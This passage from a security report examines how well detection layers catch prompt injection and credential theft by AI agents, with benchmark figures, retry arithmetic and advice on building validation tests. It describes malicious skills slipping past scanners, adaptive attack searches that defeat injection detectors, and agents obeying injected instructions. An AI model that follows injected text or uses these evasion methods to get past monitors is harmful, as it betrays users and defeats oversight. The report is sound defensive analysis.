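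The result therefore covers exact copies of three fixed strings in replies to single chat messages. The attacks did not arrive through an email or web page, and the secrets could not leak through a tool call. The researchers report no false-positive rate for the filter. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

The experiment more strongly supports their advice to keep secrets out of prompts. With no added defence and the usual safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each revealed all three secrets. A tool that logs in for the model can use a key without showing it to the model.

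### Agents that open secrets files

Secrets often sit in files with well-known names and locations, so a fixed rule can flag any attempt to open one. A rule on the agent's file-reading tool is easy to get around, because the agent can run a script that opens the file instead. Monitoring the operating system detects much of this evasion. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) used such monitoring to check that the malicious skills in their benchmark worked, recording file and network activity by the agent and by every process it started.

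Deciding whether an access is theft is harder, because legitimate tasks need the same files. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, when they searched 98,380 skills for 14 suspicious patterns, including access to environment variables, where programs often keep keys. The search flagged 4,287 skills, and they eventually confirmed 157 of these as malicious. In a separate comparison, methods that only inspected a skill's files had a precision of at most 1.1 percent.

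To separate theft from ordinary use, the researchers ran the suspicious skills in isolated containers with fake keys inside. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send a fake key to an outside server, so a skill that does is almost certainly stealing. They used these decoys and other runtime signals to narrow the 4,287 skills to 762, which two researchers then reviewed by hand.

Developers can plant decoys around a working agent too and recognise them by exact matching, but this reveals only thefts that include a decoy. The container runs also ended after 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before stealing anything could go undetected.

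No public study appears to report how often a detection layer correctly identifies an agent stealing a secrets file. A developer can reasonably require the layer to flag an agent nearly every time it opens a listed file, but would need new evidence to claim that the layer recognises 90 percent of the thefts among those cases.

### Requests for a password

A page that asks for a password contains no secret for a security layer to match, and a dishonest request can look exactly like an honest one. So the layer has to work out who is asking and whether the user meant to give them the password. No public test appears to measure how well agent security layers do this.

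The closest evidence is on injections that read like ordinary requests. Most detectors catch well under half of these at a low false-positive rate. Password requests might be easier to detect because they use a narrower vocabulary, but that vocabulary also appears in harmless text, such as the password-change confirmation that PIGuard gave its maximum score.

Limiting what the agent can give away is more dependable. A password manager normally fills in a saved password only on the site it belongs to. If the agent logs in this way and never sees the password, it can't type the password into a fake page. The user could still be fooled, so a warning remains useful even if its detection rate is unknown.

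### Skills written to steal keys

Malicious skills are the best-studied of the four events. Guo and colleagues tested twelve scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that they treated as harmless. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sources and generated most of the others with a language model. The table shows five of the configurations, and its middle column covers the 33 collected skills whose main behaviour is credential theft.

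| Scanner | All malicious skills detected | Real credential-theft skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 81.8% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 72.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 60.6% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | – | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

Sentry's scanner scored above 90 percent on the whole benchmark but caught only 27 of the 33 real credential-stealing skills. The 95 percent interval for that result is about 66 to 91 percent, so a true rate of 90 percent is possible but unlikely. The scanner also flagged 937 harmless skills. If malicious skills were as rare as the 157 in 98,380 that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, only about one alert in 150 would point to a malicious skill.

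The scanners that rarely flag harmless skills miss most malicious ones. VirusTotal, which runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, detected 99.3 percent of the 609 collected skills that deliver malware but only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials.

Part of that contrast comes from how the researchers labelled the skills. Of the 703 skills collected, 247 target cryptocurrency, and more than half of those take keys or credentials directly. Only 33 skills are mainly labelled as credential harvesting, so at least 91 others that harvest credentials are mainly labelled as something else. If all 91 are labelled as malware delivery, counting them with the 33 would raise VirusTotal's detection rate for credential harvesting from 9 to about 75 percent.

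Other studies divide the category differently. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counts issues instead of skills and classes 28 of the 337 issues in 83 malicious skills as credential compromise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, report 82.5 percent detection and 86.7 percent precision against manual labels, but they count careless code as well as theft.

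#### Scores on skills that the scanner itself found

The closest published match to a 90 percent target comes from the security company Snyk. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 3,984 skills, of which 76 were confirmed malicious. Each of Snyk's three most serious categories of check flagged 90 to 100 percent of those 76 and none of 100 popular skills.

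But the researchers found the 76 malicious skills by reviewing those Snyk's scanner had already flagged, so any it missed completely could not be counted as misses. Guo and colleagues used malicious skills from another source, and Snyk's scanner caught 77.2 percent of the real ones and 28.7 percent of the full set.

In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned 134,934 skills with a detector they built. A small model picks the passages most likely to influence an agent, and a larger model checks only those. Of the 131 skills they confirmed as malicious, 82 posed as harmless tools, and 35 of those 82 stole credentials. The detector caught 89 percent of the 35, compared with 37 percent for the larger model when it read each skill in full.

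The 89 percent has the same weakness as Snyk's figure, since every confirmed skill had been flagged by at least one of these two methods. In a laboratory test with known answers, the detector caught 11 of 21 malicious skills (52 percent) and flagged none of the 120 harmless ones.

The same researchers ran two established scanners on 65 of the malicious skills they had found. NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's caught 10. The researchers describe Cisco's as a keyword scanner, so they probably ran it without the language model that helped it reach 92.7 percent in the other benchmark.

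#### Scanners that disagree and attackers who test them

Running several scanners does not establish which skills are malicious, because scanners often disagree. In May 2026, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the OpenClaw marketplace. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9 percent were flagged by only one. Among 206 skills that the marketplace's automated review judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14.

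Those are not true detection rates, because a language model was given the scanners' results before making the final judgement. The scanners also look for different things. SkillSpector flags skills that request risky capabilities, while VirusTotal looks for known malware.

Scanners do worse against someone trying to get past them. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) that it bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on the skills.sh marketplace. It devised and built three of its four malicious test skills in less than an hour.

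A skill can also become dangerous after it passes a scan. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, the security firm AIR published a test skill that sent agents to an outside page, then changed the page after the scan. Every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill safe. AIR's claim that the skill reached 26,000 agents has not been independently confirmed, and the firm was launching its own skill marketplace. A target for skill scanning should therefore state whether it covers content that a skill fetches later.

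### How a 90 percent total hides a weak result

Suppose a developer tests a layer on 50 credential-harvesting cases and it catches 45. Its detection rate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 79 to 96 percent, so the true miss rate could be about one in five. If 40 of the cases were keys in known formats and the layer caught them all, it caught only half of the other ten.

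A larger test narrows the interval but can hide even more. The counts below are invented.

| Event | Cases | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatted key in an outgoing message | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Page or message that asks for a password | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

This layer meets a 90 percent target even though it misses 91 of 100 password requests. The imbalance can easily arise by accident, because a developer can generate thousands of formatted keys with a short script, but writing convincing password requests takes time.

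### Where 90 percent is modest, plausible or unsupported

| Event | Is 90 percent reasonable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a stored secret or decoy in text the filter screens | Modest | Any miss suggests a fault in the filter |
| Opening of a listed secrets file | Modest | A rule can flag nearly all of them if it monitors every process |
| Theft of a secrets file, as distinct from legitimate use | Unsupported | No published detection rate |
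| Key in a format the scanner has a rule for | Plausible | Results on source code range from excellent to poor, depending on the format |
| Unformatted password the system does not hold, or an encoded secret | Unsupported | Neither patterns nor exact matching can be relied on |
| Page or message that asks for a password | Unsupported | No published detection rate |
| Installed skill written to steal keys | Plausible only with many false alarms | The best scanner caught 27 of 33 and flagged nearly a quarter of harmless skills |

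A developer who wants to keep a 90 percent target should apply it to keys in known formats and require it separately for each format the organisation uses. For exact copies of stored secrets, the target should be 100 percent on every route the filter covers, and the developer should list the routes it doesn't cover. For password requests and theft by skills, developers need to measure a baseline before they can choose a sensible target.

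## How adaptation, retries and several layers change the figure

The detection rates given so far come from fixed lists of attacks. A determined attacker will keep rewording a failed attack to find a version that gets past every layer, so a layer that detects 65 percent of the attacks on a fixed list may stop far fewer than 65 percent of determined attackers.

### Detection before and after adaptation

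In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested the same detectors before and after the attacker adapted to them. They ran 100 cases from InjecAgent against two small agents, one built on Vicuna-7B and one on Llama 3 8B. An automated search then looked for extra text that would make the agent obey the injected instructions without triggering the detector.

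A classifier from ProtectAI caught 61 percent of the original attacks, which would have met a target of 60 to 70 percent. After the attacks were adapted, it caught 1 percent of those on the Vicuna agent and 10 percent of those on the Llama agent. The detection rate of a judge built on Vicuna fell from 34 percent to zero. A third detector, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, caught 65 percent of machine-optimised attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but only 1 percent of those that were.

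Agents were also more likely to obey the adapted attacks. With no defence, the Llama agent carried out 9 percent of the original attacks. After adaptation, more than half of the attacks succeeded against each defence tested. Since the ProtectAI classifier still stopped 10 percent of them, the agent must have obeyed at least 56 percent of those the classifier missed. A developer who adjusts the detection rate for adaptive attackers, but not the rate at which the agent obeys missed attacks, will therefore underestimate the damage.

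The attacker in this test had full access to the agent and the detector, including their weights. That is realistic for a detector anyone can download, but not for an agent that runs on a commercial model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from an automated search that used only each detector's score and verdict. The team attacked twelve defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

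Four of the twelve defences were detectors. The search succeeded in over 90 percent of cases against ProtectAI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71 percent against PIGuard. PIGuard may have resisted more attacks partly because it readily flags harmless text, as it did in Liu's test. A case counts as a success once the search finds any attack that works, so these rates are not miss rates per item.

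Many of the successful attacks contained no visible attempt to override the user. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the detectors could not have flagged them without many more false alarms. In effect, adaptation moves attacks from open commands, which detectors catch well, to ordinary-looking requests, which they mostly miss. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while participants in a public contest collectively succeeded in all.

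The LLMail-Inject contest shows how a fixed detector performs as attackers improve. The organisers ran a second phase with stronger defences and a blocklist that rejected close copies of earlier attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the same detectors on all the emails from each phase that had triggered the assistant's email tool. One of these detectors, TaskTracker, compares a model's internal activations before and after it reads the emails.

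| Detector | Phase 1 attacks detected | Phase 2 attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Microsoft's text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

None of the detectors flagged any of the contest's harmless emails, but those emails were synthetic. The text classifier would have met a 60 to 70 percent detection target in the first phase and missed it by a wide margin in the second. TaskTracker did better in the second phase than in the first, so attacks that become harder for one detector to catch can become easier for another.

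### What models and detectors withstood in 2026

Newer models resist copied attacks very well but are much more vulnerable to attacks that adapt to their responses. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, using injections collected mostly from real websites. The original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 percent of tasks, depending on the agent. When a second system revised each failed injection according to how the agent had responded, for up to 64 attempts in total, success rose to between 30.66 and 95.41 percent. The table shows four of the seven agents.

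| Agent's model | Original injection succeeds | Succeeds within 64 attempts | Goals that change files, messages or other data | Goals that only change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 29% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 91% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models on the original injections, but Claude Sonnet 5 did far better than GPT-5.5 once the attacker could adapt. Kimi K2 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on the original injections but was the most vulnerable of the seven to adaptive attacks. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing from a model's static score about how well it resists an attacker who adapts.

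Chen and colleagues also trained a detector on pages from their benchmark and put it in front of one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.53 percent of the pages with original injections.

| Attempts allowed | Attack success without the detector | With the detector | Share of successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% | 66% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | 10% |

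The detector caught almost 95 percent of injections but prevented only two thirds of the successes on the first attempt. The few injections it missed may have been unusually effective. Blocking a page can also let the attacker succeed when the goal is to disrupt the user's task. By 64 attempts, the detector prevented one success in ten.

It also flagged 6.93 percent of clean pages and cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 97.85 to 91.21 percent. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent or less, it would have let more attacks through from the start, so its result against adaptive attacks would probably have been worse.

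*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the strongest published result for a model on its own. Sixteen cooperating AI agents searched for injections in 100 simulated tasks. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, resisted in 87 percent of the tasks after 150 attempts and in 66 percent after the full budget of 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34 percent after 150 attempts and 10 percent after 320, and three leading open-weight models resisted in 5 percent or less after 150.

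Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker in those tests. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every task after 150 attempts. A resistance figure therefore depends on both the attacker and the defender, and may not hold against the next year's attacking models. Kurakin and colleagues also cite Google's finding that injections reused from a public human contest succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models.

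Two features of the test make the models look weaker than they might be in a product. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, and they gave the attacker harmless goals, such as logging a health reading the user never mentioned. A model may follow a harmless instruction but refuse a plainly malicious one. In a smaller experiment on AgentDojo, the researchers left Google's outside defences on and used a different attacking model, which succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 cases within 25 attempts. However, the benchmark, goals, attacker and attempt limit all changed, so the difference between the two results doesn't show how much the outside defences contribute.

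Anthropic has published attack success rates by number of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes these rates, which come from a test of coding agents by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred.

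### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose each attempt has the same chance of being flagged, *d*, independently of the others. Then

chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes = 1 − *d*^*k*

| Detection rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts needed for at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | 98.7% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 69 |

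Raising detection from 65 to 90 percent is a big improvement on a static test, but this attacker then needs only about five more attempts.

The attacker's chance of success also depends on how often the agent obeys injections that reach it. If it obeys 4 percent of them, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 34 percent chance of at least one success with no defence layer, and a 13 percent chance with a layer that blocks 65 percent of attempts. If the agent obeys 90 percent, the chance with the same layer is 98 percent.

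In LLMail-Inject, the teams that beat the text classifier sent an average of 89 emails before their first success. The averages were 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. Counts varied enormously between teams, and the averages exclude teams that never succeeded. If detection had been the only obstacle, a classifier that caught 60 percent of attacks would have blocked only one or two of a team's emails before one got through.

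The judge also shows that a defence with a very high detection rate can still be beaten often. It caught 99.4 percent of the first phase's tool-triggering emails in the later replay. But in one of the harder contest scenarios, where teams had to extract a figure from another email, 31.8 percent of the teams that attacked the judge eventually succeeded.

### If a flag ends the campaign

The arithmetic changes completely if the layer cuts the attacker off after one flag. At 65 percent detection, the attacker then has a 35 percent chance of getting anything past the layer, however many attempts they had planned, because the first one has to pass. If the agent obeys only 4 percent of what passes, the attacker can continue until the first flag, but their overall chance of success is just

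(1 − *d*) × *a* / (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *a*) = 0.014 / 0.664 = about 2 percent

where *a* is the share of missed attacks that the agent obeys. Over unlimited attempts without a cut-off, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed.

To get this benefit, the developer has to recognise that two attempts come from the same attacker. A blocked sender can open another email account, and someone who plants text on web pages can use another site. If the attacker uses ten accounts that the developer can't connect, the chance of getting at least one attempt past the layer is back to 98.7 percent.

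At a 1 percent false-positive rate, a rule that blocks a sender after one flag would block 63 percent of harmless senders within 100 emails, assuming independent errors. At 0.05 percent, it would block about 5 percent. A developer could instead send the first flagged email to a reviewer and hold the sender's later messages until the reviewer has checked it.

Repeated attempts make a campaign easier to notice. A detector that catches only 20 percent of attacks has an 89 percent chance of flagging at least one of ten attempts, and at 65 percent detection a flag is practically certain. A flag helps only if someone can tell it apart from false alarms, which is another reason to keep false positives low. The benefit also depends on the attacker practising on the live system. Anyone can download several of the classifiers that Liu tested and refine an attack in private, so the developer may see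 only the finished version.

### Why the attempts are not independent

The formula can overstate the attacker's chances. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so sending ten copies of one email leaves the chance of passing at 35 percent. There are also some tasks on which almost nothing the attacker tries works. For Claude Opus 4.5, a success rate of 4.7 percent per attempt would give 38 percent after ten independent attempts and 99 percent after a hundred. The measured rate was close to this after ten attempts, at 33.6 percent, but far lower after a hundred, at 63.0 percent.

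An attacker who learns from failures can do much better than the formula predicts. The detector in the BrowseSafe++ test blocked 94.53 percent of the original injections. If later attempts had faced the same odds, at least one injection would have passed the detector within eight attempts on 36 percent of tasks. The attacker passed the detector and achieved the goal on about 59 percent or more. After 64 attempts, the formula predicts a pass on 97 percent of tasks, but the attacker passed the detector and achieved the goal on 82.8 percent, because the agent itself resisted on some tasks.

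Attackers can also apply what they learn from one target to the next. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35 percent of tasks after 150 attempts when the attacker started each task without a record of earlier successful strategies. When the attacker kept such a record, resistance fell to 5 percent. An organisation that runs many copies of the same agent could see the same effect, since a success against one customer helps the attacker with the rest.

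Because the errors can go either way, a developer can't reliably convert a single-attempt detection rate into a success rate over ten attempts, and has to measure that rate in a test that allows ten attempts.

### What a second layer adds

Suppose a text detector misses 35 percent of attacks and a check on tool calls misses 10 percent. If their misses are independent, 3.5 percent of attacks (0.35 × 0.10) get past both. If they are not, the combined miss rate can be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, because the attacks that the text detector misses could include all or none of those that the tool-call check misses.

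The combined miss rate of 3.5 percent applies only to attacks that both layers cover. A check on tool calls can't stop an injection that only changes the agent's answer, so the other layer's miss rate of 35 percent applies to those attacks. If they make up 20 percent of all attacks and the two layers are otherwise independent, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 35 = 9.8 percent, almost three times as high.

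Abdelnabi and colleagues' replay of first-phase emails can be used to check how independent real detectors are. The table compares the share that both detectors missed with the share they would both miss if they were independent.

| Pair of detectors | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 39.6% and 23.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
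| Text classifier and TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 39.6% and 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 and with Phi-4 | 23.9% and 11.9% | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Text classifier and judge | 39.6% and 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Every pair of detectors missed more attacks than it would have if their misses were independent, but some pairs came close to that figure. The misses of the two TaskTracker versions overlapped most, as expected of detectors that work the same way. Adding the text classifier to TaskTracker with Phi-4 caught about a third of the attacks that TaskTracker missed, even though the classifier was by far the weaker detector.

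Attackers who know about both layers will look for text that passes both, so they should succeed more often than replayed attacks. In the contest scenario mentioned above, 60.0 percent of teams beat the text classifier, 44.0 percent beat TaskTracker, 52.9 percent beat spotlighting (which marks the emails as data) and 31.8 percent beat the judge. When the four were combined, 16.6 percent of teams beat them, compared with the roughly 4 percent expected if those outcomes were independent. The rate was probably higher because a team skilled enough to beat one defence was more likely to beat the others. It was still about half the rate for the judge, the best single defence. In the second phase, nobody beat the full stack when the assistant ran on GPT-4o mini, although the organisers had strengthened several defences at once.

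A second call to the agent's own model could catch many of the static attacks that the agent would otherwise obey, but it would also raise many false alarms. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to carry out tasks on pages with injections and, separately, to say whether the pages contained an injection. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model identified it as an attack when asked. Among the models prompted to act as detectors, GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate on the researchers' main measure, but it wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 percent of clean pages.

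Each added layer can raise the total false-positive rate. Two layers that each wrongly stop 1 percent of tasks will together wrongly stop between 1 and 2 percent, and nearly 2 percent if their errors are independent. If both send alarms to the same reviewer, their combined false alarms must stay within the 0.05 percent limit, so each layer needs a stricter threshold and catches fewer attacks than it would alone.

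### Limits on actions

Rewording an injection can get it past a text detector, but it doesn't change what a fixed rule allows. If a rule forbids payments to new recipients, it blocks every attempt to make one, however many times the attacker retries. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the rule permits, or get the rule changed.

Progent, a security layer from another research group, checks each tool call against rules that state which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. A language model writes the rules for each task and can revise them while the agent works, but ordinary code enforces them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on part of AgentDojo with an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They adapted their attack to try to make the rule-writing model permit the harmful action.

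| Part of AgentDojo | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack did no better than the standard one, whereas the text detectors collapsed under adapted attacks. But this attack was much weaker. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single template by hand, while Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search and recruited hundreds of people. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their wording, chosen to reassure the rule-writing model, also made the agent less likely to obey. They describe the result as preliminary and not peer-reviewed, and they work for a company whose own security tools take the same approach.

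The agent completed 45.2 percent of its tasks under attack without a defence and 27.1 percent with Progent, which also needed about fifteen times as many model calls. A stronger model might write better rules for Progent. The developers of CaMeL, another system that controls actions, report that it completes 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent without a defence, and that none of the injections it is designed to stop succeed. But a developer has to rebuild the agent to use CaMeL.

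Limits on actions also leave two gaps. First, they do not stop an injection from falsifying a summary. Attackers still achieved 91 percent of the goals that only changed the answer when the BrowseSafe++ detector was in place. Second, a rule cannot easily settle cases in which outside text is supposed to trigger an action, such as when an agent adds meeting requests from incoming emails to a calendar. The usual solution is to ask the user, which brings back approval fatigue.

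### Is partial detection worth having?

Some security researchers think a detection rate below 100% is worth very little. Narisetty and colleagues argue that "detection lost and structure won" in earlier cases where attackers disguised commands as data. For example, recognising malicious queries wasn't enough to stop SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Databases became safe from it when developers fixed the structure of each query before inserting the user's text. Simon Willison compared the two attacks when he named prompt injection in 2022. On this view, a detector may reduce the number of incidents but can't put an upper limit on it, because attackers are more likely to get past the detector the more often they try.

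The comparison is imperfect, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge, because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from data and ordinary language doesn't. An agent that reads and acts on other people's text can't yet have the equivalent of a fixed query for everything it does, so detection may be the only protection available for some tasks.

Nasr and colleagues report some of the strongest evidence against detectors, but still call them a "useful—but limited—component" of a broader defence because they can block unsophisticated attacks. They warn that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem. This is compatible with the LLMail-Inject results, in which stacking halved the number of successful teams but didn't stop them all.

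A detector's value depends largely on how many attackers persist. Suppose an organisation faces 200 attackers a year, of whom 190 try a copied injection once and ten make up to 64 adaptive attempts. At the success rates measured for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the expected number of successes would be as follows.

| Attackers | Successes without the detector | Successes with the detector |
|---|---|---|
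| 190 who try once | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 who persist | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| Total | 17.0 | 11.0 |

The detector reduces successful attacks from seventeen a year to eleven. Five of the six it prevents are by attackers who give up after one attempt. The reduction is useful if each success takes the organisation a few hours to clean up. If one success could empty a bank account, eleven a year is no more acceptable than seventeen, and the developer would have to stop the agent from making payments on its own.

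## Building a validation test that can support the claim

The rates in that estimate come from other people's agents and attacks. Detection rates vary so much between tests that a developer who wants to claim 65 percent has to measure it on tool outputs from the agent the layer will protect. Liu describes a method for recording and labelling such outputs that other developers can copy. The developer also has to collect enough test data and keep it out of tuning, or the result won't support the claim.

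### Recording harmless outputs

The developer first needs tool outputs that certainly contain no attack. Liu got them by replaying tool calls known to be correct. AgentDojo includes, for each user task, the sequence of calls that solves it. Liu ran these calls in the benchmark's default environment, which contains no injections, and saved each output exactly as the agent would receive it. The replay uses no language model, so it takes little compute and is easy to repeat. It produced the 339 clean AgentDojo outputs and the 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

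A developer can do the same with a copy of the agent's own tools, filled with invented data. The agent carries out a list of typical requests, someone checks the results, and the developer saves the tool calls for replay. The data should include long email threads, full web pages and error messages. Liu's outputs came from tidy simulated databases, and Liu expects real outputs to be messier and to produce different rates.

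Recorded live traffic would be more realistic, but nobody can be sure it is free of injections, and it contains other people's information. The June draft of AMTSO's guidelines allows only synthetic or approved data in the test environment.

### Inserting attacks and labelling the outputs

Next, the developer lists every field that an outsider could write to, such as the body of an email, the description of a calendar event or a product review. When Liu added attacks to τ-bench's product names, past orders kept the name recorded at the time of purchase, as they would in a real shop, so the attack appeared only where a seller could have put it. Liu notes that another placement could favour different detectors, so testing attacks in every listed field is better than using only the most convenient one.

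The developer then replays the same calls, compares each output with its clean version, and labels the output as injected if the two differ. An identical output counts as harmless, even if there is an attack elsewhere in the same task.

Liu tried to label the outputs by searching them for the attack text, which looks simpler, but the search missed one of the three attack templates. AgentDojo breaks long text into lines when it writes out a record, so that template's text no longer matched, and the search labelled every output containing it harmless. Each template accounts for 144 injected outputs, and the test has 585 outputs that are actually harmless. With the wrong labels, a perfect detector would appear to flag 144 of 729 harmless outputs, a false-positive rate of about 20 percent.

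The comparison works only if the same call gives the same output twice. Timestamps, random identifiers and search rankings can change between runs, so the developer should run the clean replay twice before adding any attacks, then fix or ignore whatever differs.

An injected label shows only that the attacker's text reached the output. To meet AMTSO's condition for a valid test case, the developer also has to run the agent on each attack with the layer switched off and confirm that the attack works. If a robust agent obeys 4 percent of injections on the first try, the developer needs about 10,000 candidates to find 400 that succeed.

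Retrying each attack finds more that succeed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tried five malicious tasks 25 times each on an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent, according to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). The test plan should state how many times the developer will try an attack before discarding it.

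A developer with a robust agent should start with attacks that have beaten other robust agents. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

Detection rates are worth reporting both for all injected outputs and for only those whose attacks worked. In LLMail-Inject, successful attacks were much easier to detect than the rest, so the two rates may differ widely.

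### Adding harmless items that look like attacks

Ordinary tasks may produce few of the outputs that cause false alarms, so the developer should add some. Examples are password confirmations, security newsletters, support tickets that quote a phishing message, and emails asking a colleague to forward a file. AMTSO's draft also suggests summaries of web pages that use security terms, and the normal registration of a tool from a trusted server.

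Look-alikes need their own false-positive rate. Suppose the test has 6,000 ordinary outputs and 300 look-alikes, and the detector flags 30 of the look-alikes and nothing else. The combined rate is 0.48 percent, almost ten times the reviewer's limit of 0.05 percent, but it depends on how many look-alikes the developer added. Separate rates of zero for ordinary outputs and 10 percent for look-alikes don't depend on that mix, and they show which outputs need attention.

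### Holding out whole families and sources

The developer now divides the material into three sets. The first is for comparing detectors and adjusting their settings, the second is for fixing the threshold, and the third is for one final test.

A random split would put variants of the same attack in more than one set. Drawing training and test attacks from the same source can also inflate a detector's score, even if no attack appears in both sets, as PIGuard's 95.1 percent on BIPIA shows. Liu also cites a study by Fomin, who trained detectors on 18 datasets and found that they scored lower when tested on a dataset left out of training.

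It is safer to keep whole attack families and sources out of the first two sets. For example, a developer might tune the detector on override commands from two public collections, then test it on commands from a third and on requests that read like ordinary work. The harmless outputs need the same treatment, with some mailboxes or tools appearing only in the final test. If there are too few families for this, the developer can hold out each one in turn, tuning on the others and testing on the one held out. The lowest result is a more cautious guide than the average to how the detector will handle a new family.

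CAISI used a similar design to test attacks. Its staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest existing one. The new attack's success can't have come from fitting it to the test tasks, because the team developed it on different ones.

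NIST has also started testing models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026). A company can do this on a small scale by giving the final test set to someone who doesn't work on the detector.

### Three errors that inflate the result

A detector may have been trained on the test data. The usual sign is a high score on a public benchmark and a much lower one on new material. If the detector's training data is public, the developer can search it for the test examples. Liu searched PIGuard's training data for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack and the first 120 of each clean text, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. The data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31 percent of the clean emails. The overlap in clean emails matters too, because a detector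 that has learned that an email is harmless is less likely to flag it in the test.

Such a search finds only exact copies, and most developers don't publish enough of their training data to search. The alternative is to use attacks written after the detector's release. For example, Liu's judge was a Llama model whose training data ended six months before AgentDojo came out, so it can't have memorised AgentDojo's attacks.

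The second error is to choose the threshold on the test set, which becomes apparent when a fresh sample produces more false alarms than the limit allows. With 585 harmless outputs, a 1 percent limit allows five false alarms. If the developer sets the threshold so that exactly five outputs exceed it, the true false-positive rate could be between about 0.4 and 2 percent, with an almost even chance that it is above 1 percent. To be 95 percent confident of staying within the limit, the developer could allow only one false alarm in the 585, which would also lower the detection rate.

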